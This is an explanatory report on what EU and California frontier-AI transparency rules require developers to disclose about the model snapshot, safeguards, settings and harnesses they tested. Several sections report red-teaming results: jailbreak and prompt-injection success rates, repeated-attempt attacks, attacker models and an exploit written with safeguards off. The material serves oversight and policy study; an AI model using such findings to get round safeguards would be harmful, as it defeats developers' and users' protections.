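# What frontier AI transparency rules require developers to disclose about the configurations they tested

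## What is a tested configuration, and why does it matter which one a report describes?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by hacking or making biological weapons, and how well its safeguards withstand misuse. Transparency rules for frontier AI set out what the developer must then disclose, and to whom. A product name like "Claude Opus 5" covers several forms of one model, with different safeguards and settings, and a test result applies only to the form that the developer tested. The tested *configuration* is the exact combination of model snapshot, safeguards and settings that produced the result, and it may differ from the configuration that users get.

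Developers disclose their test results mainly under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and their own custom of publishing system cards. The Code's safety and security chapter is for providers of models that pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Providers that sign it send a Safety and Security Model Report to the European AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties that the Code spells out are mandatory. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release for customers, researchers and the general public. System cards are voluntary, so the developer chooses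 what to include, except where it also uses the card to meet a legal duty.

### The parts of a configuration

The lowest layer of a tested configuration is the snapshot, one fixed set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer saves many snapshots during training and can later replace the one behind a product without renaming the product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) therefore distinguishes a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which refers to a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one unchanging artifact. An early snapshot can be stronger than the released one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

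One product can also use several sets of weights at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI tested both with known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). On requests about non-violent crime, the reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%, so a single figure for "GPT-5" would have depended on which model replied.

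Safeguards come in layers. For its general approach, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of abuse. Trained refusals are encoded in the model's weights. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation. Classifiers are separate detectors that screen the model's inputs, outputs, or internal activity.

Changing any one layer can change a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model avoided helping with harmful requests 96.34% of the time through the developer API without a system prompt, and 98.54% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai with one. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, since the API figure mixes runs with and without extended reasoning and the claude.ai figure has only runs with it. Classifiers matter at least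 as much. Anthropic also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. An automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, and in 0.18% once Anthropic switched on detectors that inspect such material first.

A classifier can even change which model answers the user. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves a reply from the older Opus 4.8. A test of Fable's weights alone would not cover that reply.

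Settings are the options a developer, customer or tester chooses when running the model. One is reasoning effort, which can make a model more or less safe. Anthropic tested the same prompt-injection attack with and without extended reasoning, leaving out the extra detectors. The attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts with extended reasoning and 17.44% without it, whereas Opus 5 did slightly better without it. It is therefore risky to assume that a result from one reasoning setting holds for another. OpenAI made that assumption for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which runs more computation in parallel. It treated the ordinary reasoning model's safety results as strong proxies and did not rerun the tests. The assumption may well have been right, but readers cannot check it from the card.

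Tools and the number of attempts can matter even more. VentureBeat reported on prompt-injection tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the breach rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, each with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for *p* = 0.178 passes 98% by the 20th attempt. The measured rates were lower even after 200 attempts, evidently because some scenarios take far more attempts to breach than others. The single-attempt rate therefore can't be used to calculate the rate after many attempts, so a developer has to measure the rate at each number of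 attempts and say which it is quoting.

A tested configuration also includes the surrounding software, often called a scaffold or harness, which turns a model into an agent or a pipeline. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, both with direct calls and inside three scaffolds, and scored about 60,000 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into sub-tasks for separate calls and then merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Part of that drop occurred because the split often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which doesn't necessarily mean the model became less safe. Individual models also moved in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 lost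 16.8 points under map-reduce and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The study is a single-author preprint that uses fairly mild proxies for safety, and the choice of benchmark explained far more of the variation than the scaffold did (15.1% against 0.5%). Still, a small change in the pooled average is poor evidence about how any particular model behaves in any particular scaffold.

Finally, the access tier is a class of users or products with its own safeguards, such as consumer chat, the developer API or a programme for vetted specialists. Anthropic lifts some of Opus 5's cybersecurity blocks for defenders who pass its verification, and has also released one model under two names with different safeguards. Two customers can therefore use the same weights and get quite different answers to the same request.

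### One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The effect of settings is easiest to see in a September 2026 case unrelated to safety. ARC-AGI-3 is a capability benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same day.

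The scores came from two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
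|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness: 62.7% comes from a "max" run and 99.9% from a "high" one. When effort is equal, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Effort barely affects scores under the Provider Adapter. It affects them a lot under the Standard harness, but more effort doesn't always raise them, and Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

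OpenAI had found the same pattern in July with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model retained its reasoning and condensed its history, as it does in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs on Astra support its finding. Both harnesses are useful because the shared one allows a fair comparison between developers, and the adapter gives a better idea of what the model does in the form its developer intended.

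Confusion arose when people reported scores without their harness labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%. Developers also make mistakes. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had run the original evaluation with a misconfiguration.

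### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure what users can obtain from it. The two kinds of test need opposite configurations, and mixing up the tests causes much confusion about safety results.

In a capability test, a refusal looks the same as a failure, so any safeguard left on can hide ability. It is best to switch the classifiers off and, where trained refusals would interfere, to use a helpful-only version of the model, which has had its refusal training removed or never received any. The test also needs good elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time to bring out the model's full abilities. The Astra scores show how far results can fall short without it, and a hacking test run in a harness that discards the model's reasoning would presumably understate the model's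 skill in the same way. Measuring full ability is useful even for a well-protected model, because someone may find a jailbreak or steal the weights.

The results of a safeguard test describe the product people use only if the test was run with the same model snapshot, system prompt, classifiers and access tier.

Anthropic tested the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 5 both with and without safeguards. With the default safeguards off, the model wrote a full working exploit against Firefox 147's JavaScript engine in 131 of 250 trials, run without the browser's process sandbox. To test the safeguards, Anthropic gave a helpful-only attacker model up to 400 calls to get the protected Opus 5 to help with tasks such as ransomware and data theft, and it reports a very low success rate. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours on similar tasks and completed one.

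The Firefox figure and the attack results can both be accurate and still mislead readers if the report does not specify which test produced each. A reader who mistook the Firefox figure for a safeguard result would conclude that any customer can get a browser exploit about half the time. One who mistook the attack results for a capability result would conclude that Opus 5 is bad at hacking and that a jailbreak would not matter much.

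Testing the exact product that users are served is difficult. Anthropic ran its jailbreak tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, reasoning that its safeguards generally work equivalently across snapshots. That argument is reasonable for a classifier that reads only the text of a conversation, but weaker for trained refusals, which are encoded in the weights, and for detectors that read the model's internal activity. The harmful-request scores reflect trained refusals and, on claude.ai, the system prompt, but not the real-time detectors that run in production. They therefore probably understate how well users' requests are protected, but readers cannot tell by how much.

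### The refusal operating point

Safeguards that block harmful requests also block some legitimate ones. A configuration's refusal operating point is the balance between these two effects, and describing it requires both the share of harmful requests refused and the share of legitimate requests refused.

A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks a larger share of both harmful and harmless requests. Trained refusals and system prompts produce a similar trade-off without an explicit threshold. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than on the API, but it also refused more harmless ones (0.47% against 0.09%). These refusal rates, too, exclude the production classifiers, so customers may have more requests blocked than either figure suggests.

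One model may need several operating points because its users differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard blocks 98% of harmful requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 requests it blocks 98 harmful ones and about 500 legitimate ones. A developer might accept that tradeoff for dangerous subjects. Among vetted security professionals, perhaps only one request in 100,000 is harmful, so the same safeguard would block about 500 legitimate requests to stop one harmful one. Those professionals also lose more from each wrong block because penetration testing is their job.

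Developers also change how strict their safeguards are over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false positives. A refusal rate measured at launch may therefore be out of date a month later, even if the weights haven't changed.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the safeguards just as robust. The drop could come from a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, or from a higher blocking threshold that lets more of both through. To tell which, a reader would also need the share of harmful requests that each version stopped, measured on the configuration that produced the block count.

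## What must developers tell the EU about versions, safeguards and settings?

Developers that sign the EU Code must describe to the AI Office the versions of a model they offer, the safeguards on them, and how they ran their tests. They need not label each result with the exact model snapshot tested or report a score for every access tier, and the public may see only a summary. Most of these duties are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, one of three chapters that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its ten commitments are divided into numbered measures. Commitment 7 covers the Model Report, Commitment 10 covers other records and publication, and Appendix 3 sets out how signatories must test.

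### A "model" is a family of versions

The chapter's duties apply to a "model", which the glossary defines broadly. A model may have many versions, such as ones fine-tuned for different purposes or ones with different tools or safety mitigations (the Code's term for safeguards). When signatories assess and mitigate risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no mitigations, and any version in wide use. The glossary defines "including" as the start of a minimum list, so signatories must cover all of these versions and may have to add others.

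A version in this sense is close to a configuration, because new tools or safeguards make a new version even if the weights stay the same. The model that Anthropic released under two names with different safeguards would be one model with two versions. Reasoning effort is harder to classify because the glossary's examples, which are not exhaustive, don't include it. Signatories recognise in a recital that the computing resources available when a model runs affect what it can do and how well its safeguards work, so a signatory could hardly ignore effort in its risk assessment. But the signatory could still list a single version, with "low" and "max" as settings.

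Under the definition, a developer must assess both the helpful-only version and the well-protected consumer product that most people use. The definition settles only which versions belong in the risk assessment, while Commitment 7 determines how much the developer must report about each one.

### Which versions are on the market

Under Measure 7.1(3), the Model Report must describe the versions that the signatory offers, uses or is about to offer, and how their systemic-risk mitigations and risks differ. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a list of access tiers. For a model like Claude Opus 5, Anthropic would have to explain that vetted defenders face fewer cybersecurity blocks than ordinary customers, and how much that changes the risk. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the report must also cover versions available only to the company's own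 staff, which may include its least restricted one.

The measure sets no format for the "description", however, so the level of detail could vary widely. One signatory might submit a table that gives the system prompt and classifiers for each version, while another might write a paragraph saying that enterprise customers have somewhat lighter filtering. Signatories agree in the recitals that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, which gives the AI Office grounds to reject such a vague paragraph for a dangerous model. Smaller companies may give less detail.

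### Which system prompt?

Measure 7.1(4) requires signatories to explain how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. They must also provide "the system prompt", wording that implies each model has only one.

In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that signatories must provide the prompts for all of their own AI systems that use the model. Chan, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which had different prompts in its chat product and its API. Only the chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. If the AI Office saw only one prompt, it could misjudge how well xAI guards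 against manipulation in the other product. Chan also relies on the recital about context, in which signatories accept that risk assessment should cover the software around the model.

This reading is persuasive, and the glossary supports it. If "model" covers every relevant version, an account of how the signatory intends the model to operate should cover every version's prompt. But this is one researcher's interpretation, not the AI Office's, although Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the groups behind the chapter, gave feedback on the brief. Chan also argues that even if Measure 7.1 required only one prompt, the AI Office could probably request the others under Measure 10.1, as part of the description of how the model fits into AI systems.

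Chan doesn't think the duty extends to prompts that other companies write when they build products on the model, because a signatory cannot foresee those prompts before launch. Any use of the model through those products therefore involves prompts that the Model Report does not contain.

The AI Office would learn more through this duty than from published prompts alone. When Chan wrote in March 2026, xAI had published prompts for its Grok 4 API, chat assistant and X assistant, and Anthropic had published prompts for its web and mobile apps. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none. All four have signed the safety chapter (Google DeepMind through Google), so they must each give the AI Office at least one prompt for each model that the chapter covers.

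### The safeguards, and the risk without them

Measure 7.3(2) requires the Model Report to describe all of the signatory's safety mitigations and their limitations. The signatory must also explain how the mitigations meet Measure 5.1, which requires them to be appropriate and sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the signatory releases and distributes the model. The European Commission's text gives examples that match most layers of a configuration: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on API access for users the signatory has not vetted. A report that described the filters but omitted a vetted-access programme would be incomplete.

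Signatories need not break down the list of safeguards by version. To work out which users get which safeguards, the AI Office would have to combine the full list with the description of differences under Measure 7.1(3), which works only if the signatory wrote that description carefully. No clause mentions the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, so a signatory could report that it screens for biological weapons without saying how strictly, unless the strictness counts as one of the limitations it must describe.

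Measure 7.3(1)(d) directly addresses the difference between what a model can do and what users can get from it. For each systemic risk, the signatory must compare the risk with mitigations in place and the risk "with the model fully elicited". For the hacking tests of Opus 5, this would mean comparing what the unprotected model could do, such as writing Firefox exploits, with what attackers got from the protected one.

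The required comparison, however, is between estimates of risk, not test scores. Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical". A signatory could arguably comply by writing that the risk from cyberattacks is critical without mitigations and moderate with them. The AI Office would still need to know which version "moderate" described, since the risk may differ between a model's consumer and specialist tiers.

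The signatory must also justify its decision to go ahead. Under Measure 7.2, it explains why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. The margin has to take account of possible under-elicitation and of attackers getting around the safeguards. If the justification depends on a classifier, then switching the classifier off for more customers is presumably one of those conditions, so this measure could reveal which parts of a configuration matter most. (Signatories judge acceptability partly by "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of capability or risk and have nothing to do with access tiers.)

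### How the developer tested the model

The most demanding clause for configurations is Measure 7.3(1)(e). Signatories must provide all the results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. They must also describe:

- how they conducted the evaluations, and which tests and tasks they used;
- how they scored them;
- how they elicited the model;
- how the scores compare with human baselines (where applicable), across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings.

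If a hacking test produced gaps between harnesses and effort levels like those in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, a signatory could not give the AI Office only the results from the weaker harness. It would also have to report the other results, because they are plainly relevant to what an attacker could achieve, and explain how the harness and effort level changed the score. It would give the number of attempts when describing how the test was scored.

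Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires the signatory to support these descriptions with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The samples could show that the test differed from what was reported, for example that the model had no tools or that the evaluators counted a refusal as a failure to solve the task.

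Five samples are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a flaw affects a share *q* of runs, the chance that at least one of five independent random samples shows it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^5. That is about 97% for a flaw in half the runs, but 41% for a flaw in a tenth of them, where reaching 90% would take 22 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must then supply a sufficiently large number. But the AI Office must first suspect a problem, which is unlikely if the five samples show none.

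The signatory also describes the access and resources it gave its internal and external evaluators. This can show whether external evaluators tested the helpful-only version or only the product. The Model Report must include any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

### The duty to test the right configuration

Appendix 3 limits which configurations a developer can choose to test. Without that limit, the reporting duties would not achieve much, because a developer could test an unhelpful configuration and describe it accurately.

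Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art. The European Commission's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting computing time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match the context in which they expect the model to be used, for instance by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tools. That context includes integrations the signatory plans or is considering. It also includes integrations the signatory knows are used with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

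A developer that sells a coding agent therefore cannot rely on tests of the bare model in a chat window. If its products preserve the model's reasoning between requests, as OpenAI's do, a test that discards the reasoning would not match the expected use. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators also need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might make the model seem less capable than it is.

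Appendix 3.3 requires more testing of safeguards the more the signatory relies on them. Suppose one developer argues that its model is too weak to help with bioweapons, while another admits that its model could help but says that classifiers prevent it. The second developer must test its classifiers much more thoroughly, including under attack. This is a sensible way to divide effort, and it suggests that a tier with unusual safeguards needs its own test whenever the case for releasing the model depends on those safeguards.

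The general standard of rigour in Appendix 3.1 indirectly requires the tested safeguards to be the ones in the product, though no clause in Appendix 3.3 states this outright. Under Appendix 3.1, evaluations must have external validity, meaning their results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. One way to show this is to document the test environment and how it differs from real conditions. A developer that attacked an outdated classifier and reported the result as if it described the current one would not meet the standard.

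### What the duties leave out

No clause on the Model Report requires developers to give a fixed identifier for the snapshot they tested. The best argument for such a duty is that evaluations must be reproducible. Nobody can reliably reproduce a result with different weights, so a careful signatory has to record which snapshot it used. But the glossary only gives examples of how to demonstrate reproducibility, such as giving the AI Office the evaluation code and data, and none of them is a snapshot identifier. The chapter does require version numbers in changelogs, but these are for the documents, not the models.

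Anthropic ran its jailbreak tests of Opus 5 on an earlier snapshot and disclosed this in the system card. Under the Code, it should probably tell the AI Office too, because the difference affects how the test was conducted and whether the result applies to the product. A less scrupulous company could write that it had tested "the model", which the Code defines to include many versions, and its report would not look incomplete.

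It is less clear whether signatories must provide a score for every access tier. The more natural reading is that they must cover every widely used version in their risk assessment, by testing it or by argument, and compare scores for the versions they actually tested. A stricter reading would require a score for each widely used version, because signatories must evaluate "the model", which generally covers all of those versions, and must explain how scores compare across versions. But the glossary says that "model" refers to the relevant versions "as the context requires", and signatories need not repeat assessments that remain appropriate. A developer could test the tier with the weakest safeguards and argue that the others are at least as safe. The AI Office would then know roughly how risky that tier is, but it might not have a score for the tier that most people use.

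Signatories also do not have to weight results by use, although they must supply some of the information that a weighted figure would need. Measure 7.1(2) requires a description of how people have used the model and how the signatory expects them to use it, and the appendix on sources of risk lists the numbers of business users and end users. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories how analysing a model's use after deployment can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). But a weighted average needs each tier's score and its share of requests, and a general description of use does not give those shares.

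The disclosure requirements only partly cover refusals. The list of refusal topics under Measure 7.1(4) is not expressly limited to systemic risks, so on a literal reading it covers everything the developer wants the model to refuse. Chan reads the measure more narrowly, as covering intended behaviour that matters significantly for systemic risk. On either reading, the signatory lists what it intends the model to refuse but need not measure how often the model wrongly refuses other requests.

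Even for weapons-related subjects, the AI Office may not learn how often safeguards block legitimate requests. Signatories must test whether their safeguards stop harmful requests, but no measure requires them to count the legitimate ones blocked. A recital encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly harming useful biomedical work, but it creates no duty to report how well a method does that. The omission makes sense in a chapter about systemic risk, because refusing to help a biology student doesn't endanger the public. But it leaves the regulator unable to tell a more accurate classifier from a more lenient one.

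The AI Office could settle some of these questions without rewriting the Code, because signatories agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. An easy first step would be to issue guidance that "the system prompt" means every system prompt in the signatory's own products.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public receives

Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may not redact it unless national security law requires them to.

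Developers can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the description of versions and the test results. So for about three weeks after launch, the AI Office might know why a developer considers a model safe without knowing which configurations the developer tested.

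Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give them to the AI Office on request. Measure 10.2 covers what they publish, which is far less.

| | In the Model Report | On the AI Office's request | In the public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Versions on offer or in use, and how their mitigations and risks differ | Detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems | No specific requirement |
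| Safeguards | All safety mitigations and their limits, refusal topics, the system prompt | Detailed description of safety mitigations | High-level description |
| Settings | How the signatory elicited the model, and how scores compare across settings | Detailed description of evaluations, including strategies | No specific requirement |
| Results | All relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | More random samples | High-level description of the risk assessment results |

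Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the developer decides first. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publication would add nothing. Outside researchers could reply that they sometimes find errors a regulator misses, but they would have to persuade the developer or the AI Office before seeing the summary. The developer may remove from the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information.

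Some removals are reasonable, because publishing a classifier's threshold or a list of prompts that got past the classifier could help attackers. The date of a snapshot or the reasoning effort used in a test would rarely help them much, but a signatory can omit both because the summary only has to describe results and mitigations at a high level.

The developer need not publish a summary at all for a "similarly safe or safer" model. This category is for models that are no riskier than a "safe reference model", which is either one that has been through the Code's full risk process or one that was already on the market when the chapter came out. For a reference model of either kind, the signatory must know enough about it and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

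1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A new flagship model will seldom qualify for the exemption from publishing a summary, because developers build flagships to outperform older models. The exemption is more likely to apply to small, cheap models, which many people may use. For this comparison, "model" means a single version, and it is unclear whether a developer with one qualifying version is also exempt from publishing summaries for the others. The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies.

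### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose AI models except some open-source ones, not just those with systemic risk. Signatories must document at least the information listed in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, but they don't have to use the form itself. One field is for the model's unique identifier, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and the names of its publicly available versions. Another is for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash of files the developer distributes or the URL endpoint of a hosted service.

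The evidence is much stronger for models that people can download. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash, so a hash of the weights identifies one snapshot. A URL endpoint is the address to which users send requests, and the developer can replace the weights behind it without changing the address. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which users reach through the company's servers, an endpoint would show that the service is genuine but not which snapshot is running. Developers supply either kind of evidence only "where available".

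Developers also state on the form how they distribute the model, such as through an API or an enterprise subscription, and whether users can access the weights. This information overlaps with a list of access tiers, but it is organized by distribution channel rather than by safeguards, so a vetted security firm and an ordinary customer who use the same API would come under the same entry. Developers also report how much computing power the model uses on a benchmark task they choose, but the reasoning effort on that task need not match the effort used in any safety test. The form has no fields for the results of safety tests or the settings used in them.

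The AI Office does not get this information automatically either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires it to request particular items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. By contrast, signatories must give companies that build products on the model the items meant for them without waiting for a request. These items include the version names but not the evidence of authenticity. If such a company needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A company whose product depends on a certain safeguard could use this right to ask whether the developer's published results came from tests with that safeguard on.

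Signatories must update the documentation when they release updated versions of the model, and keep earlier editions until ten years after the model went on the market. Over time this could give regulators a history of the version names. The public has no right to see the documentation, although the chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

### Developers that have not signed

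The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. The European Commission's official text of *Article 53*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to document the model's testing process and evaluation results, and to give this technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt from these duties only if they pose no systemic risk.

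Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation. Its first section applies to general-purpose models, and signatories cover it by documenting the items in the Model Documentation Form. The second applies only to those with systemic risk, and signatories cover it with the records they keep under Measure 10.1, which describe in detail the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, its safety mitigations, and how it fits into AI systems. The Commission can amend the annex as technology develops, so it may be able to require more detail about tested configurations from both signatories and non-signatories.

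Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Training with more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, is enough to put a model in that category. The European Commission's safety chapter cites Article 55 as the legal basis for its commitments on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, cybersecurity, and reporting serious incidents.

A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". Chan quotes Commission guidelines that suggest a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its own measures with those in an approved code. The developer would not have to provide five random samples from each evaluation or compare scores across settings, but it would have to explain why its own measures were enough. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected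 it. For signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have met their obligations under the Act. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models from before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in early September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few that make models with systemic risk. The page listed xAI separately because it signed only that chapter. xAI must give the AI Office Model Reports for Grok models with systemic risk, as OpenAI must for GPT-6 Astra. But it has not committed to documenting the items in the Model Documentation Form, and it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's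 transparency and copyright duties.

Meta was not on the list. For a Muse model with systemic risk, the company would still have to document its tests and their results under Article 53, but it has not committed to submitting a Model Report to the AI Office by launch or to describing how the safeguards differ between versions.

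## What must developers publish under California law, and do New York and Illinois ask for more?

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, but not to say which snapshot, safeguards or settings they tested. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same list of required contents. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, and New York lets its regulator consider further reporting requirements. New York's legislature originally required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but it repealed that requirement in March 2026.

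Unlike the EU's Model Report, California's transparency report is public, and no state office receives a fuller version of it.

### The contents of a transparency report

SB 53's disclosure duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, in force since January 2026. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the text. Under subdivision (c), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must give:

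- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output (such as text or images) that the model supports;
- its intended uses;
- any "generally applicable" restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large frontier developers must also summarise:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own safety framework;
- the results;
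- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

Neither list includes the tested snapshot, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolds or number of attempts. The release date doesn't identify the tested snapshot, because it would be the same whether the developer tested the final snapshot or an earlier one.

The item on restrictions comes closest to covering safeguards, but a developer could satisfy it by stating that customers may not use the model to build weapons, without mentioning the classifiers that enforce the rule. The words "generally applicable" also seem to exclude restrictions that apply to only one access tier.

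A large developer could therefore write something like "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework, and found the risks acceptable with our safeguards in place. One outside firm took part in the biological tests." With a sentence or two on other steps, that arguably covers all four summaries. A reader would not learn which safeguards the developer meant, or whether the outside firm tested the same model that customers use.

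A court might well reject a bare percentage as too thin to be a summary under the Act, but it is much harder to see how it could derive a duty to identify the snapshot. The best argument for requiring more is that a test result means little without a description of what the developer tested, so a summary of "results" that omits the configuration arguably fails to summarise the assessment. The full Act, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports a generous reading. Courts must construe it liberally, and the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the opening findings. However, the legislature asked only for summaries and set no standard format for them.

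The Act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It covers only foreseeable and material risks that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Most of the safety scores in a system card concern lesser harms, so the developer can leave them out of the transparency report. Even some hacking tests may fall outside the definition, such as a test of whether a criminal can get help writing ransomware, because a human would be in charge of the attack.

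### Which models, companies and releases the Act covers

The threshold for a general-purpose model to be a "frontier model" is 10^26 computing operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned version of a covered model is also covered.

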